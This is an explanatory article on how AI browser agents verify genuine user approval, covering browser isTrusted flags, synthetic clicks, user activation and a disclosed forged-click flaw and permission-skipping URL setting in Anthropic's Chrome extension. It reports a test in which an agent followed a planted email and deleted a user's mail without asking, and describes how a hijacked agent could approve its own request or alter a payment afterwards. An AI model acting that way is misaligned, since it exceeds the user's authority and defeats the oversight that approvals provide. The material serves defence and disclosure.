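# Validating Genuine User Approval Before an AI Agent Acts: Synthetic Events, isTrusted Checks and Their Limits

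## What an approval has to prove before an agent acts

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a user through a browser, applications or commands. Unlike a chatbot that only explains an invoice, an agent can open the supplier's site, fill in the form and pay it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 such products as of the end of 2025. To be included, a product had to be able to pursue a loosely stated goal, make at least three tool calls (requests from the model to run other software) on its own, and change things on a computer as well as read them. All five browser agents in the sample used web pages much as a person does, by clicking, typing and navigating.

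Many of these actions, such as sending mail or running a command, are privileged, meaning that they use the user's accounts, money, files or system rights. Most products show the user a request and wait for an answer before taking at least some privileged actions. An approval is the user's recorded decision that a particular action may go ahead. The approval surface is the page, panel, system dialog or device that shows the request and takes the answer.

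*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while running. Staufer and colleagues found that command-line agents asked before editing files or running commands, while browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as signing in or paying. One browser agent, Perplexity's Comet, continued on its own once the user had started it.

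### Why products ask first

An agent can make mistakes even when no one is attacking it. Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that Gemini, when operating the browser for a user, may click the wrong button, put the wrong quantity in a cart or complete a purchase without permission. The page also says the user is responsible for the result, including unexpected purchases.

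The other reason is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Anthropic's August 2025 post *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a test of its Claude browser agent. An email made to look like it came from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and added that no further confirmation was necessary. The agent deleted the user's mail without asking. Across 123 test cases, prompt injection attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time with no defences and 11.2 percent with the defences in place at the time.

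The rate has since fallen a long way. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* puts it below 0.08 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, in internal tests that combine attack techniques already known to work. The tests differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, and Anthropic warns of new attacks that its tests did not cover. The confirmation step is meant to stop attacks that get past the model.

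*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) says that Google's agent checks with the user before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, before it signs in with a stored password, and before it makes a purchase, sends a message or takes another consequential step. A fixed list of sites triggers the first check. For purchases and messages, Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause", because software has to recognise that a step is consequential before it can ask about it. If the agent misses such a step, it never asks for approval, so verifying the user's click can't help.

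### Asking before each action and acting without asking

Products commonly let users choose whether an agent asks before each action or acts without asking. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes both modes for its Chrome extension. "Manually approve" (formerly "Ask before acting") pauses the agent until the user answers. "Skip all approvals" (formerly "Act without asking") removes the pause and does not replace it with an automatic check. Anthropic has since added a third mode, "Automatically approve", in which software screens each action and stops to ask the user only when needed. This mode is the default in the newer of the extension's two side panels.

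Even in the asking mode, one click can authorize many actions. In the older side panel, the user approves a plan, and the agent then works independently on the websites in that plan, with further prompts for sensitive steps such as downloading a file. The newer panel prompts the user for each action but offers "Allow all for this website" next to "Allow this time only". A forged click on the broader button is far more useful to an attacker than one on the narrower button.

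In the mode without questions, the click that starts the task may be the only decision the user makes. Anyone who can fake that click can get the agent to do most of what follows without the user's approval. However, Anthropic requires explicit permission in every mode for changing permission settings, granting authorizations and entering potentially sensitive information into websites. It also forbids some actions outright, including purchases.

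### One payment of 40 euros

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, in a product that allows payments. The agent finds the invoice and prepares the transfer. A panel then appears with a request to pay 40 euros to the named supplier and two buttons, Allow and Deny. The user presses Allow.

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI began rolling out to a limited group of US subscribers on November 13, 2026, is a close commercial parallel. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*, the user sees the merchant, the items, the total and the chosen card before confirming, and each authorisation leaves a record of the purchase. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) adds that the user approves every purchase with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check, after which the card network issues a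 substitute card number for the payment. OpenAI plans to let users set rules in advance for routine purchases, with limits on amount, category and period, so a single approval would cover many payments.

In the 40-euro example, the press of the button passes through several hands before any money moves. The operating system reports it to the browser. The browser creates an event, the object that informs a page's code of a click or a key press. The code behind the Allow button reacts to the event and sends a message to the privileged code, the part of the product that can actually pay, and that code carries out the transfer. By the end of the chain the product is treating one click as proof of five things:

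1. The input did not come from a script. Code in a web page can build a click and dispatch it to a button while nobody is touching the mouse. Browsers record the difference in a property of the event, isTrusted.
2. A person made the input, and not other software. A program outside the page can move the pointer and press the button through the operating system, and the browser then receives what looks like ordinary input.
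3. The approval reached the privileged code from the right sender. If that code accepts a message that reads "allowed" from anyone, the button hardly matters. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from the red-team study *Agents of Chaos* in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, and that person was not the agent's owner.
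4. The person saw a true description and meant to agree. The panel may show 40 euros and the supplier's name while the pending transfer has a different payee. Or the user may have thought that the button closed an advertisement.
5. The action executed is the one approved. The amount or the payee can change after the click, and the same approval may set off the payment twice.

A check on one of these gives little assurance about the rest. Suppose the user really presses Allow on a panel that shows the right name and the right sum, 40 euros, and the agent then changes the pending request to 400 euros. The click passes every test, but the supplier receives 360 euros too much.

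Kodathala and colleagues propose a shorter criterion. An approval protects an action only if an attacker who has taken over the agent cannot produce the approval, and the approval commits to exactly the action that executes (they call this commitment effect binding). The first condition comes from authentication theory. A password and a one-time code typed into the same phishing page amount to one factor, because one attacker collects both. Likewise, an approval that the agent can supply for itself adds nothing to the agent's own decision. Their criterion treats the agent as the adversary, but others can also attack a click on Allow, some without involving the agent. They also set aside the case where a person knowingly approves a harmful action from an accurate description, which would satisfy all five claims and still cause harm.

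Payment law already sets rules for some approvals. Article 5 of Regulation (EU) 2018/389, on strong customer authentication, requires payment providers to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and any change to either must invalidate the authentication code. The rule applies only to payment providers handling payments, so it doesn't cover an agent that asks to delete a folder or forward a contract.

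The approval also matters after the payment, when a purchase is disputed. In the Los Angeles Times article *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping* (2026), Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, says Visa will largely apply its usual rules to disputes over agents' purchases, checking whether the consumer really intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He says the new difficulty is with cases where both did their part and "something happened in the middle". In the 40-euro payment, the middle includes every step between the button and the transfer.

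### Pages, scripts and extensions

Much of that middle lies inside the browser. A browser represents each web page as a tree of elements, such as headings, text fields and buttons, called the Document Object Model (DOM). Scripts, the programs that run in the page, read and change the page through this tree. A script can attach a function to a button, and the browser runs that function whenever a click event reaches the button.

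Browsers separate websites by origin, the combination of scheme, host and port (for instance, https, shop.example and 443). A script from one origin cannot ordinarily read a page from another or press its buttons. Parker describes this same-origin policy as one of the fundamental boundaries of Chrome's security, and notes that agents inherently work across it, such as when they collect a list on one site and fill a cart on another. Without restrictions, a compromised agent could carry data between sites that the browser otherwise keeps apart. To prevent this, Chrome limits the agent to origins relevant to each task.

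Extensions can also work across origins. An extension is a program that the user adds to the browser. It has its own pages, such as a side panel, and background code that can use browser functions unavailable to ordinary websites. To work on a website, it places a content script inside the page. Google's *Content scripts* explains that this script can read the page, change it and pass information to its parent extension. The extension's developer declares which sites the script runs on, from a single newspaper's site to a much wider set.

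Chrome runs content scripts in "isolated worlds", where each has variables that the page's scripts and other extensions cannot access, but they all share the page's DOM. In an example from Google's documentation, the page's script and a content script each attach a function to the same button, each using its own variable named "greeting", and one click produces both greetings. A content script from an unrelated extension can therefore find an Allow button in the page, change the text beside it or dispatch a click to it. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's Chrome extension accepted a click forged in this way.

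### Who could fake or misuse the click

Five parties could turn the 40-euro approval to their own ends, and they start from very different positions.

| Party | What it can reach | What it could do to the 40-euro approval |
|---|---|---|
| A script in the page | The elements of its own page, including an Allow button there | Dispatch a click nobody made, or alter the amount on display |
| Another installed extension | The elements of every page its permissions cover | The same, on sites that belong to other companies |
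| A program on the computer | Mouse and keyboard input, through the operating system | Press Allow so that the browser receives ordinary input |
| The agent, after reading hostile text | The pages, tools and chat open to it, and the wording of its own requests | Press Allow itself, misdescribe the payment or change it afterwards |
| A website that deceives the user | What it displays in its own pages | Lead the user to press the real button without recognising it |

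Even when a site is honest, the script in its page may come from another company that supplies advertising or analytics code. That code runs with the page's own origin, but it cannot touch a button in an extension's side panel, which is one reason to ask for approval there.

What a hijacked agent can do depends on what the attacker controls. Kodathala and colleagues assume a worst case in which the attacker controls the agent's memory, its tools, its chat with the user, the computer it runs on and any credential stored there. A passkey (a cryptographic login key) kept on the same computer then offers no independent protection. An attacker who can only plant hostile text in an email has less control. The text can influence what the model writes and which tools it uses, within the product's limits. That may still be enough to make the agent approve its own request, if the agent can click on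 the page that displays it.

The deceptive website has the least technical access of the five, but that is enough because it tricks a real person into clicking. A test for forged input won't detect the deception. The script in the page can easily forge a click, but the browser marks the event as synthetic.

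## How browsers mark an event as trusted or synthetic

Browsers mark every event object with a property named isTrusted. It is true if the browser dispatched the event (a trusted event) and false if a script created and dispatched it (a synthetic event). The name is misleading because a true value does not mean that a person acted.

### From the mouse button to the handler

When the user presses the mouse button over Allow, the mouse reports the press to the computer. The operating system works out which window is under the pointer and passes the press to the program that owns it, here the browser. The browser finds the page at that spot, then the Allow button within it. It creates pointerdown and mousedown events for the press, then pointerup, mouseup and click events for the release. *UI Events* (2024), a draft from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines the mouse and keyboard events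 as extensions of the basic event object in the DOM Standard. WHATWG, a standards group run by the browser makers, maintains the DOM Standard.

That standard has a procedure called "fire an event" for events that originate in the browser. In the version Denicola reviewed in 2016, the browser sets the event's type (such as click), sets isTrusted to true, fills in the remaining attributes and dispatches the event. In the current version, the browser sets isTrusted to true slightly earlier, when it creates the event object, and particular callers can override the value with false.

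To dispatch the event, the browser sends it down the page's tree from the window to the button and then back up. Along the way, it runs every handler that a script has attached for that type of event and passes them all the same event object. The browser sets isTrusted before the first handler runs, so a handler on the button and a handler on the whole page read the same value.

Pressing Enter while the Allow button has keyboard focus also produces a click event. The browser fires this event, so isTrusted is true, and a product that accepts only trusted clicks still works for people who use a keyboard.

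No step in this chain examines the hand on the mouse, so input from automation software goes through it in the same way.

### A click made by a script

One way a script can produce a click is to build an event object, give it a type and send it to an element with dispatchEvent(). The DOM Standard requires browsers to set isTrusted to false when a script initialises an event. The source code of Servo, an independent browser engine, includes the same rule as a numbered step, as shown on the documentation site docs.rs.

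The dispatchEvent() method then sets isTrusted to false again, so even a genuine event becomes untrusted when a script redispatches it. Suppose the user clicks "Show details" on a page that also contains an Allow button. A script can keep that click event and later dispatch it to Allow, but isTrusted is false when the button's handler receives it. Olli Pettay, a Mozilla engineer who posts as smaug---- (2024), gave this rule when a colleague asked how the property worked.

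A script can also call the button's click() method. The browser creates this event, but isTrusted is still false. The *HTMLElement#click* test in web-platform-tests (WPT), a suite that browser makers share, calls click() on an element and checks that the handler receives an untrusted event before the call returns.

The exception exists because of pop-up windows. Mozilla's security review of click() for Firefox 5 treated the resulting event as synthetic and untrusted so that a page could not use it to get around the pop-up blocker. Ian Hickson, then editor of the HTML Standard, gave the same reason on the W3C's bug tracker in 2014. The person who raised the question there noted that Internet Explorer 11 marked such clicks as trusted.

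Marking a click as untrusted does not stop it from working. A synthetic key press ordinarily types nothing, but a synthetic click follows a link, ticks a checkbox or submits a form much as a real one does. Kacmarcik (2014) traced this to the 2010 draft of DOM Level 3 Events, which said that most untrusted events should not trigger default actions but made an exception for clicks. Anne van Kesteren, an editor of the DOM Standard, later wrote the behaviour into that standard (van Kesteren, 2016, *Define special dispatch behavior for click events*), but browsers had always treated synthetic clicks specially. A click handler on an Allow button also runs whether or not the click is trusted, so the handler's author has to add any check that rejects untrusted clicks.

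### Why a script cannot change the value

The property began as an attribute called "trusted" in the same 2010 draft. *ISSUE-126* (Schepers, 2010) records a request to rename it isTrusted, because Firefox's engine, Gecko, already had a property of that name and websites seemed to be using it.

Scripts could originally fake the value of isTrusted, a problem a developer reported to Mozilla in 2011 (dhtmlkitchen, in *Make Event.isTrusted Unforgeable*). The property was read-only, but it was defined on the prototype, a shared object from which all events inherit. A script could therefore give an event its own isTrusted property that returned true, and handlers would read that instead of the browser's value.

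The reporter feared that pages could use the trick to open pop-ups. A test showed that they could not, because Firefox's pop-up blocker read the flag from the browser's internal object, which the script had not altered. Mozilla closed the bug as invalid.

Two years later a commenter reopened it with a different case. Malware often adds scripts to a bank's web pages but can't replace the bank's own code. If the malware also couldn't overwrite isTrusted, the bank could protect its customers, at least for a while, by ignoring synthesised events. The commenter said that sites meanwhile had to use one of two workarounds, either fetching the original property reader from the prototype and applying it to the event, or checking whether a script was running when the event arrived. The second workaround was weak because, as Boris Zbarsky of Mozilla pointed out, many trusted events also arrive while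 a script is running, and a script could delay its forged event so that no trace of the script remained.

The standard's editors then made the property "unforgeable", and Firefox adopted the change in version 27. The browser now defines isTrusted on each event object, and scripts cannot write to it or redefine it. Assigning true to it has no effect, or raises an error in JavaScript's strict mode, and the event constructors ignore any value a script supplies for it. Ahmed (2024), a Chrome engineer, reported that a script could not construct a pointer event with isTrusted set to true or change the value on an existing one.

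### Chrome's decision to add it

Chrome lacked the isTrusted property for years. A January 2012 patch to add it to WebKit, the engine Chrome then shared with Apple's Safari, stalled over doubts about the property's name and purpose. In June 2015, after Chrome had moved to its own engine, Blink, *Intent to Implement and Ship* (Buchanan, 2015) proposed adding isTrusted, primarily for browser extensions. Its example was Password Alert, a Google extension that warns people who type their Google password into another site. The extension needed to distinguish events that came from the user from those that came from a script in the page.

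Buchanan expected little benefit for ordinary websites. In the discussion that followed, one participant argued that a shop could use isTrusted to protect its Purchase button from other scripts in the same page. Adam Barth, a browser security engineer, replied that such scripts control the environment in which the shop's handler runs. He gave the example of an attacker who adds a fake isTrusted to the prototype. Zbarsky pointed out that this fails on real event objects because the property is unforgeable, but he agreed with Barth's conclusion. An attacker can replace addEventListener(), the function that registers handlers, and pass the shop's handler an invented object that isn't an event.

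Extensions are in a better position, because the page cannot replace the browser functions that a content script uses in its isolated world. The page can still dispatch a click to an Allow button that the extension placed in the DOM, but the extension's handler receives a real event object whose isTrusted value the page could not have altered. Rick Byers, another Chrome engineer, considered the reset inside dispatchEvent() the primary security property because dispatching is the main way for an event to pass from one world to another.

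Byers also thought the name confusing and suggested that "isNotDispatchedByScript" would fit the specification better. A colleague, Fady Samuel, reported that Android offered no way to tell program-generated input from a person's. Byers replied that Chrome probably shouldn't reflect that difference in isTrusted even if it could. Barth wanted to leave the property out because developers would assume it provided security. The proposal passed on July 1, 2015, largely for compatibility with Firefox and Internet Explorer. It needed three approvals, and the last approver stated that the property solved no security problem between scripts in the same page.

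Safari's engine added support the next year. *Refine SimulatedMouseEvent to support Event.isTrusted* (Tan, 2016) split the code that simulates clicks into one path for scripts and another for the browser, so that each could set its own `isTrusted` value. The Chinese page *Event:isTrusted 属性* on MDN, the web developer reference hosted by Mozilla, lists the property as available across browsers since September 2016.

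Developers still usually check isTrusted inside the event handler, and they have to remember to write that check. Gecko already let Mozilla's own code specify, when registering a handler, whether to receive untrusted events. van Kesteren (2021) favoured a similar filter for the web at large, and Browning (2021) suggested an option called trustedOnly, which would make the browser discard synthetic events before the handler ran.

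### Trusted events that a script can cause

The meaning of isTrusted is easy to get wrong, and reference works have done so. The Chinese MDN page says that the value is true when a user action triggered the event. An earlier English version, which survives in web.nodejs.cn's *Event*, said that click was the one event for which isTrusted is always false, which, read literally, would make every real click untrusted. Ahmed (2026) questioned that sentence in March 2026 in *Should click.isTrusted always be false?*, after finding that the Chrome, Firefox and Safari engines all mark a click as trusted if and only if it comes from the browser. Pettay, again as smaug---- (2026), replied within minutes that "MDN is wrong, or super weirdly worded" and that the special case was the click() method.

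The newer English wording, which JetBrains' *isTrusted* reproduces, corrects this by defining a trusted event as one that the browser generated, "including via user actions and programmatic methods such as HTMLElement.focus()". When a script calls focus() on a text field, the browser moves the cursor there and fires focus events, which are trusted even though no one touched the keyboard or mouse.

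A script can also send data to another window with postMessage(), and the receiving window gets a message event with isTrusted set to true. Van Kesteren (2016) listed such messages among the events that have to be trusted, and found no simple rule that covers every case. An approval panel that accepts the message "allowed" because its event is trusted has therefore not checked the sender.

Forms create a more serious problem, since many approval pages are forms. A product might make Allow a form's submit button and check isTrusted on the submit event. If a script calls click() on the button, the click event is untrusted but still starts the submission, during which the HTML Standard requires the browser to fire a submit event. The browser fires this event itself, so isTrusted is true and the forged approval passes the check.

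In a browser test on Ben Nadel's blog, *Exploring Event.isTrusted in JavaScript*, the focusin, click and submit events were all trusted when they came from real input. When a script triggered the same interactions, only the click event was untrusted.

A script can also submit a form without a click. In *Intent to Implement and Ship*, Chrome's Tamura (2019) proposed requestSubmit(), a form method that validates the form and dispatches the submit event as a built-in submit button's click() does. The resulting event is trusted for the same reason. The handler can't rely on the event's submitter property either. According to MDN's *HTMLFormElement*, this property identifies the button that started the submission, but a script can pass any of the form's submit buttons to requestSubmit(), and the property will identify that button. The older submit() method sends the form without firing a submit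 event, so a check in the submit handler never runs.

The change event of a checkbox or radio button has the same weakness. Another test from WPT dispatches a synthetic click to a radio button and waits for the resulting change event. Under the HTML Standard, the browser fires this change event, which makes it trusted. A product that asks the user to tick "I approve this payment" would therefore receive a trusted change event after a forged click. Reading the box's state later is no safer, because a script can set the box to ticked without firing any event.

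Until 2026, Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, could mark some script-generated clicks as trusted. A click on a label, such as the words beside a checkbox, makes the browser send a second click to the control that the label describes. When a script called click() on the label, the first click was untrusted, but Chromium could mark the second as trusted. Zhou, in *[wpt-sync] Sync PR 58393*, describes a fix that makes the second click trusted only if the click that triggered it was trusted, or if no earlier event triggered it. In affected versions, a correctly written isTrusted check on a labelled checkbox could have accepted a forged click.

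| What happens | Event that the handler receives | isTrusted |
|---|---|---|
| A person clicks a button with a mouse | click | true |
| A person presses Enter on a focused button | click | true |
| A script builds a click and calls dispatchEvent() | click | false |
| A script dispatches a genuine click a second time | click | false |
| A script calls click() on a button | click | false |
| A script calls click() on a label | click on the labelled control | false (possibly true in Chromium before the 2026 repair) |
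| A script calls focus() on a text field | focus, focusin | true |
| A script calls click() on a submit button | submit, after the untrusted click | true |
| A script calls requestSubmit() on a form | submit | true |
| A script calls submit() on a form | no submit event | none |
| A script dispatches a click to a checkbox or radio button that changes its state | change, after the untrusted click | true |
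| A script calls postMessage() | message | true |
| Automation software injects mouse input | click | true |

### A handler that checks the click

An approval handler should therefore test the click on the button itself and act on that event alone. In JavaScript the check takes one line:

```js
allowButton.addEventListener("click", (event) => {
  if (!event.isTrusted) return;
  sendApproval(requestId);
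});
```

The second line ends the function if the click is synthetic, before it does anything else. The button should have the type "button" so that clicking it doesn't also submit a form and trigger approval by a second route. If the page needs a form for other purposes, the form's submit handler must not be able to approve the action.

If the approval stays in the submit handler, cancelling untrusted clicks on the button blocks a submission that begins with click(), but not one that begins with requestSubmit(), which produces no click to cancel.

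The code also has to run where the page cannot interfere with it, either in the extension's own page or in a content script's isolated world. If it shares an environment with hostile scripts, the handler could receive the kind of invented object that Zbarsky described. Even without such interference, the check only covers this handler, so another script that can call sendApproval() directly does not need to forge a click.

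Developers can test the check by calling allowButton.click() and confirming that it sends no approval. Adding the check may break some existing tests that use click() to simulate a user's click. Removing the check to make those tests pass would let synthetic clicks approve actions again.

Chrome applies a similar rule to its permission elements, which are buttons that websites can include to request browser permissions. According to the *Untrusted event* explanation in Chrome's developer tools, these elements respond only to actual user clicks, not to simulated ones such as those from click(). A command-line option turns the protection off for testing, so the rule depends on how someone started the browser.

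### User activation

Browsers also record whether the user has recently interacted with a page. WHATWG's HTML Standard calls this user activation and defines it in the chapter *User interaction*. User activation exists mainly to stop pages from doing intrusive things unprompted, such as opening windows while the user is only reading.

Only certain inputs create user activation. Nguyen (2023), in *[user-activation] Fix html/user-activation/activation-trigger-pointerevent.html WPT*, quotes the standard's list, which requires an event to be trusted, so synthetic clicks never count. The event must also be of a suitable type, such as pressing a mouse button or pressing any key other than Escape or a shortcut the browser reserves. A WPT test checks that a mouse activates the page when the button goes down, while a finger or pen does so when it lifts. According to MDN's *Sticky activation*, moving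 the mouse or turning its wheel does not count, because people often do these things without meaning to interact with the page.

The click event isn't on the list. With a mouse, the page is already active before the click event exists.

There are two kinds of activation. Transient activation lasts a few seconds, and sticky activation normally lasts as long as the page. Both come from one stored number, the time of the last activating input. If that time is *t*, the current time is *now* and the browser's limit is *d*, the conditions are:

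- transient activation: *t* ≤ *now* < *t* + *d*
- sticky activation: *t* ≤ *now*

Before any input, *t* is positive infinity, so neither condition holds. Some features use up the activation by setting *t* to negative infinity. The transient condition then fails, but the sticky one still holds because the user has interacted with the page. Servo's code quotes these special values from the HTML Standard.

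Each browser sets its own limit on how long transient activation lasts. Safari's engine moved to five seconds after Rousso's *increase transient activation duration to 5s* (2022) proposed matching the other browsers. WebKit's *The User Activation API* explains that the few seconds give a page time to finish work such as processing an image before offering to share it, and that the page cannot read the timer. Scripts can only get a yes or no, from `navigator.userActivation.isActive` for transient activation and `navigator.userActivation.hasBeenActive` for sticky activation.

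Opening a window with window.open() requires transient activation and, according to MDN's *Transient activation*, may use it up. If a page tries to open two windows after one press, the browser may therefore block the second. Sharing through navigator.share() and switching to full screen also require transient activation. Less intrusive features, such as making a phone vibrate, require only sticky activation.

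User activation is hard to rely on for approvals because the browser stores when the user acted, but not what they acted on. Suppose the user presses the mouse in a page's search field, and two seconds later a script calls click() on the page's Allow button for a payment. The scripted click has isTrusted set to false, but isActive is true because of the earlier press. A handler that checked only isActive would allow the payment. With a five-second limit, isActive would be false six seconds after the press, but hasBeenActive would still be true.

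Under the HTML Standard, input in an embedded frame also activates the pages that contain it, so a press on an advertisement can activate the shop page around it. Chromestatus (2025) announced in *Intent to Ship* that Chrome would also preserve sticky activation when the user moves to another page of the same origin, partly so that phones could show the on-screen keyboard without another tap. An approval page could then have hasBeenActive set to true before the user has touched the page.

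The set of inputs that count as user activation may also grow. Jesup proposed in July 2026 that the standard include gamepad input, which Chromium already treats as activation. Moving a stick in a browser game would then satisfy the same test as pressing a key.

Requiring isActive as well as isTrusted adds a little protection. If a script triggers a trusted submit event while the user is away, isActive will be false and the handler can refuse. But the script can wait for the user's next press anywhere in the page and act within the following seconds.

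A user may have had another purpose for an input, even if it is real, recent and aimed at the right page. *Browser basics user gestures* (2020) describes a site that asks the visitor to hold down the Enter key. The key press allows the site to open a pop-up containing a page from the visitor's bank or shop, and the held key then confirms a transaction there.

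## The forged click in Claude for Chrome

Anthropic's Chrome extension had a click handler that never checked isTrusted. Manifold Security, a security company, reported the omission to Anthropic in May 2026 and published its findings in July. Another extension could forge a click to start a task in which Claude opens the user's Gmail. In the default mode at the time, Claude still could not read any mail until the user pressed a separate approval button. Most news coverage called the product Claude for Chrome, but Anthropic's pages call it Claude in Chrome.

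### From the button to the side panel

The extension ran a content script on claude.ai, the website where people chat with Claude. The script waited for a click on an onboarding button that offered new users a ready-made task. According to The Hacker News, the button carried a task identifier, a short label in the page's markup. When it detected a click, the script read the identifier and looked it up in a fixed list. If it found a match, it sent a message to the extension's privileged code, and the side panel opened with that task's prompt loaded.

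The list held nine tasks. Three were practice prompts for new users, and three worked on DoorDash (food delivery), Salesforce (customer records) and Zillow (property listings). The other three used the person's Gmail, Google Docs and Google Calendar. Some tasks took actions as well as reading data. TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* describes one that found promotional messages in Gmail and clicked their unsubscribe links, and another that modified sales leads in Salesforce. According to Clubic's *Claude pour Chrome*, the calendar access included creating meetings.

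Anthropic had introduced the list in May in response to ClaudeBleed. The security company LayerX had shown that this flaw let any script running on claude.ai send Claude any prompt. The list stopped attackers using this route from writing their own prompts, but they could still choose one of the nine tasks and decide when it started.

Another extension with access to claude.ai could trigger this without a click from the user. Because content scripts share the page's DOM, the extension could add an element that the handler would treat as the onboarding button, give it one of the nine identifiers and dispatch a click to it. The browser correctly set isTrusted to false, but the handler didn't check the value and opened the panel as it would have for a real click.

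Manifold demonstrated this with six lines of JavaScript in the browser's console, a developer tool that runs code inside the current page. The log recorded isTrusted as false, but the extension accepted the click anyway. The test is a fair substitute for a hostile extension, since clicks from the console and from an extension reach the handler through the same DOM. The same-origin policy prevents an unrelated website from carrying out the same attack.

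The attacker therefore needed the user to have installed a second extension that could run scripts on claude.ai. Clubic calls this a common permission. How much the attacker gained depended on which other sites that extension could access. If it could access every website, the attacker could read Gmail directly and had little reason to use Claude. The flaw mattered more if the extension could access claude.ai but not Google's sites, as might be the case for a tool that organises chats. A forged click could then make Claude carry out tasks in the user's mail, documents and calendar. TechRadar adds that such abuse may be hard to detect, because the browser's activity and network connections can look normal.

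### What the user still had to approve

In the default mode, then called "Ask before acting", the forged click opened the panel and loaded the Gmail task. An approval box then appeared, and Claude read nothing unless the user approved. The script had forged the user's request for the task but not the approval. In the 40-euro invoice example, this would be like a stranger asking the agent to make the payment while the user still gets the panel with Allow and Deny.

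The box protected the user only if they noticed that they had not asked for anything. This may be hard to notice because the request came from the genuine extension, in its usual place, and proposed one of Anthropic's own sample tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) warns that a user might see only a normal-looking interaction or a brief permission prompt.

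With "Act without asking" switched on, no box appeared and the task ran immediately. Users who chose this mode presumably expected that only they would give Claude tasks.

Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 in the default mode and 9.6 with "Act without asking" on, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a ten-point scale on which High starts at 7.0 and Critical at 9.0. The handler and the forged click are the same in both modes. The default mode scores lower because a person has to press the approval box before Claude can touch the account. CVSS measures how severe a flaw is, not how likely anyone is to exploit it, so the scores don't account for how many people used the riskier mode or had a hostile extension installed. Manifold assigned the scores itself. As of July 14, The Hacker News had found no advisory from Anthropic and no entry for either finding in CVE, the public catalogue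 of software vulnerabilities.

Several accounts did not clearly distinguish starting a task from approving it. Techlicious wrote that two flaws let a malicious extension trick Claude into "handing over" the user's Gmail, Docs and Calendar data, without separating the two findings or mentioning the approval box in its opening summary. TechRadar wrote in its summary that synthetic clicks bypassed checks designed to confirm real user actions, but the handler had no such check, and the approval box still worked. Malwarebytes treated the finding as part of ClaudeBleed and listed sending email and cloning private GitHub repositories among the possible results. An attacker would need a free choice of prompt to do either, which the fixed list no longer allowed by this route. IT-Branschen was more careful and reported Manifold's point that the flaw did not allow arbitrary prompts.

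"Handing over" is also doubtful because The Hacker News describes Claude reading the mail, not the other extension receiving it. Claude's answer appears in the side panel, and one extension's content script cannot read another extension's panel, so an attacker would probably need a further step to get the data out. The Docs task may offer one, since it has Claude read the comments on the user's latest document. Other people may be able to write those comments, so an attacker could leave hostile instructions in one and then use the forged click to make Claude read them. The instructions would still have to get past Claude's defences against prompt injection.

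Those defences do little against the forged click. Manifold classed it as indirect prompt injection under the OWASP Top 10 for language model applications, a widely used list of security risks. That category fits only loosely, because Anthropic, not an attacker, wrote the text, and the model was right to treat it as a task. The claim that the user had asked for the task was false, but the model had no way to check it. Manifold got the same result with the panel set to Opus, Sonnet or Fable, as expected when the flaw is in code that runs before the model receives anything.

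### A permission mode in the panel's address

Manifold's second finding was that a setting in the side panel's address could turn off every permission check. The panel is a web page inside the extension, and its address can carry settings after a question mark. If the address contained skipPermissions=true, the panel started with the checks off, without the user having to click or agree to anything. A red banner warned that Claude could now take most actions online, but it appeared only after the session had started.

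The setting had a legitimate use in scheduled tasks, which repeat automatically at times the user chooses. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* record that the extension gained them in November 2025. A task that runs every morning at six can't depend on someone being there to press Allow. According to TechRadar, this feature was the only part of the extension that was supposed to build an address with this parameter.

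Nobody outside the extension could build such an address in version 1.0.80, so the second finding would not have worked as an attack on its own. Manifold was concerned that the panel obeyed the parameter without checking where the address had come from, so a later mistake elsewhere in the extension could switch off approvals. The Hacker News gives three examples: a message handler that accepts an address from outside, an error in the code that builds the panel, and a flaw in the extension's options page that lets an attacker run a script there. Combined with the forged click, any of these might have allowed a silent read of the user's mail, even if the user had never turned on "Act without asking".

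Manifold proposed that the panel stop reading its permission mode from the address and always start by asking. Taken literally, that would break scheduled tasks. To keep them working, the extension could store a record when the user sets up the schedule. The panel would then use the address only to identify the task, and would check the stored record for permission before running anything unattended.

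### Why Anthropic closed both reports

Manifold tested version 1.0.72 and reported the two findings through Anthropic's bug bounty programme on May 21, 2026. Anthropic acknowledged the reports the next day and later closed both.

Anthropic closed the forged-click report because it was already tracking the underlying problem, the extension's trust in whatever happens on claude.ai, under the earlier ClaudeBleed report. It told Manifold that the ClaudeBleed report "remains open pending a complete fix." Anthropic closed the other report as informative, a label for findings it did not think needed a fix. It reasoned that only the extension ever set the parameter, and only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended.

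Manifold answered the first argument by pointing to later versions of the code. Anthropic had marked its internal report as resolved before June 9. On July 7, Manifold examined the newly released version 1.0.80 and found the click handler and the panel's start-up code byte-for-byte identical to those in version 1.0.72. Anthropic had published eight releases in between. The Hacker News pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether "resolved" meant a fix was coming or Anthropic had accepted the remaining risk.

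The Hacker News also downloaded version 1.0.80 from the Chrome Web Store, unpacked it and checked all 90 of its JavaScript files. The onboarding handler had no isTrusted check, so it responded to any matching click, and the panel still took skipPermissions from its own URL. Reading code does not prove that an attack works, but Manifold had run the forged click against the same version. Together, the two checks leave little doubt that the extension users had installed in mid-July was vulnerable.

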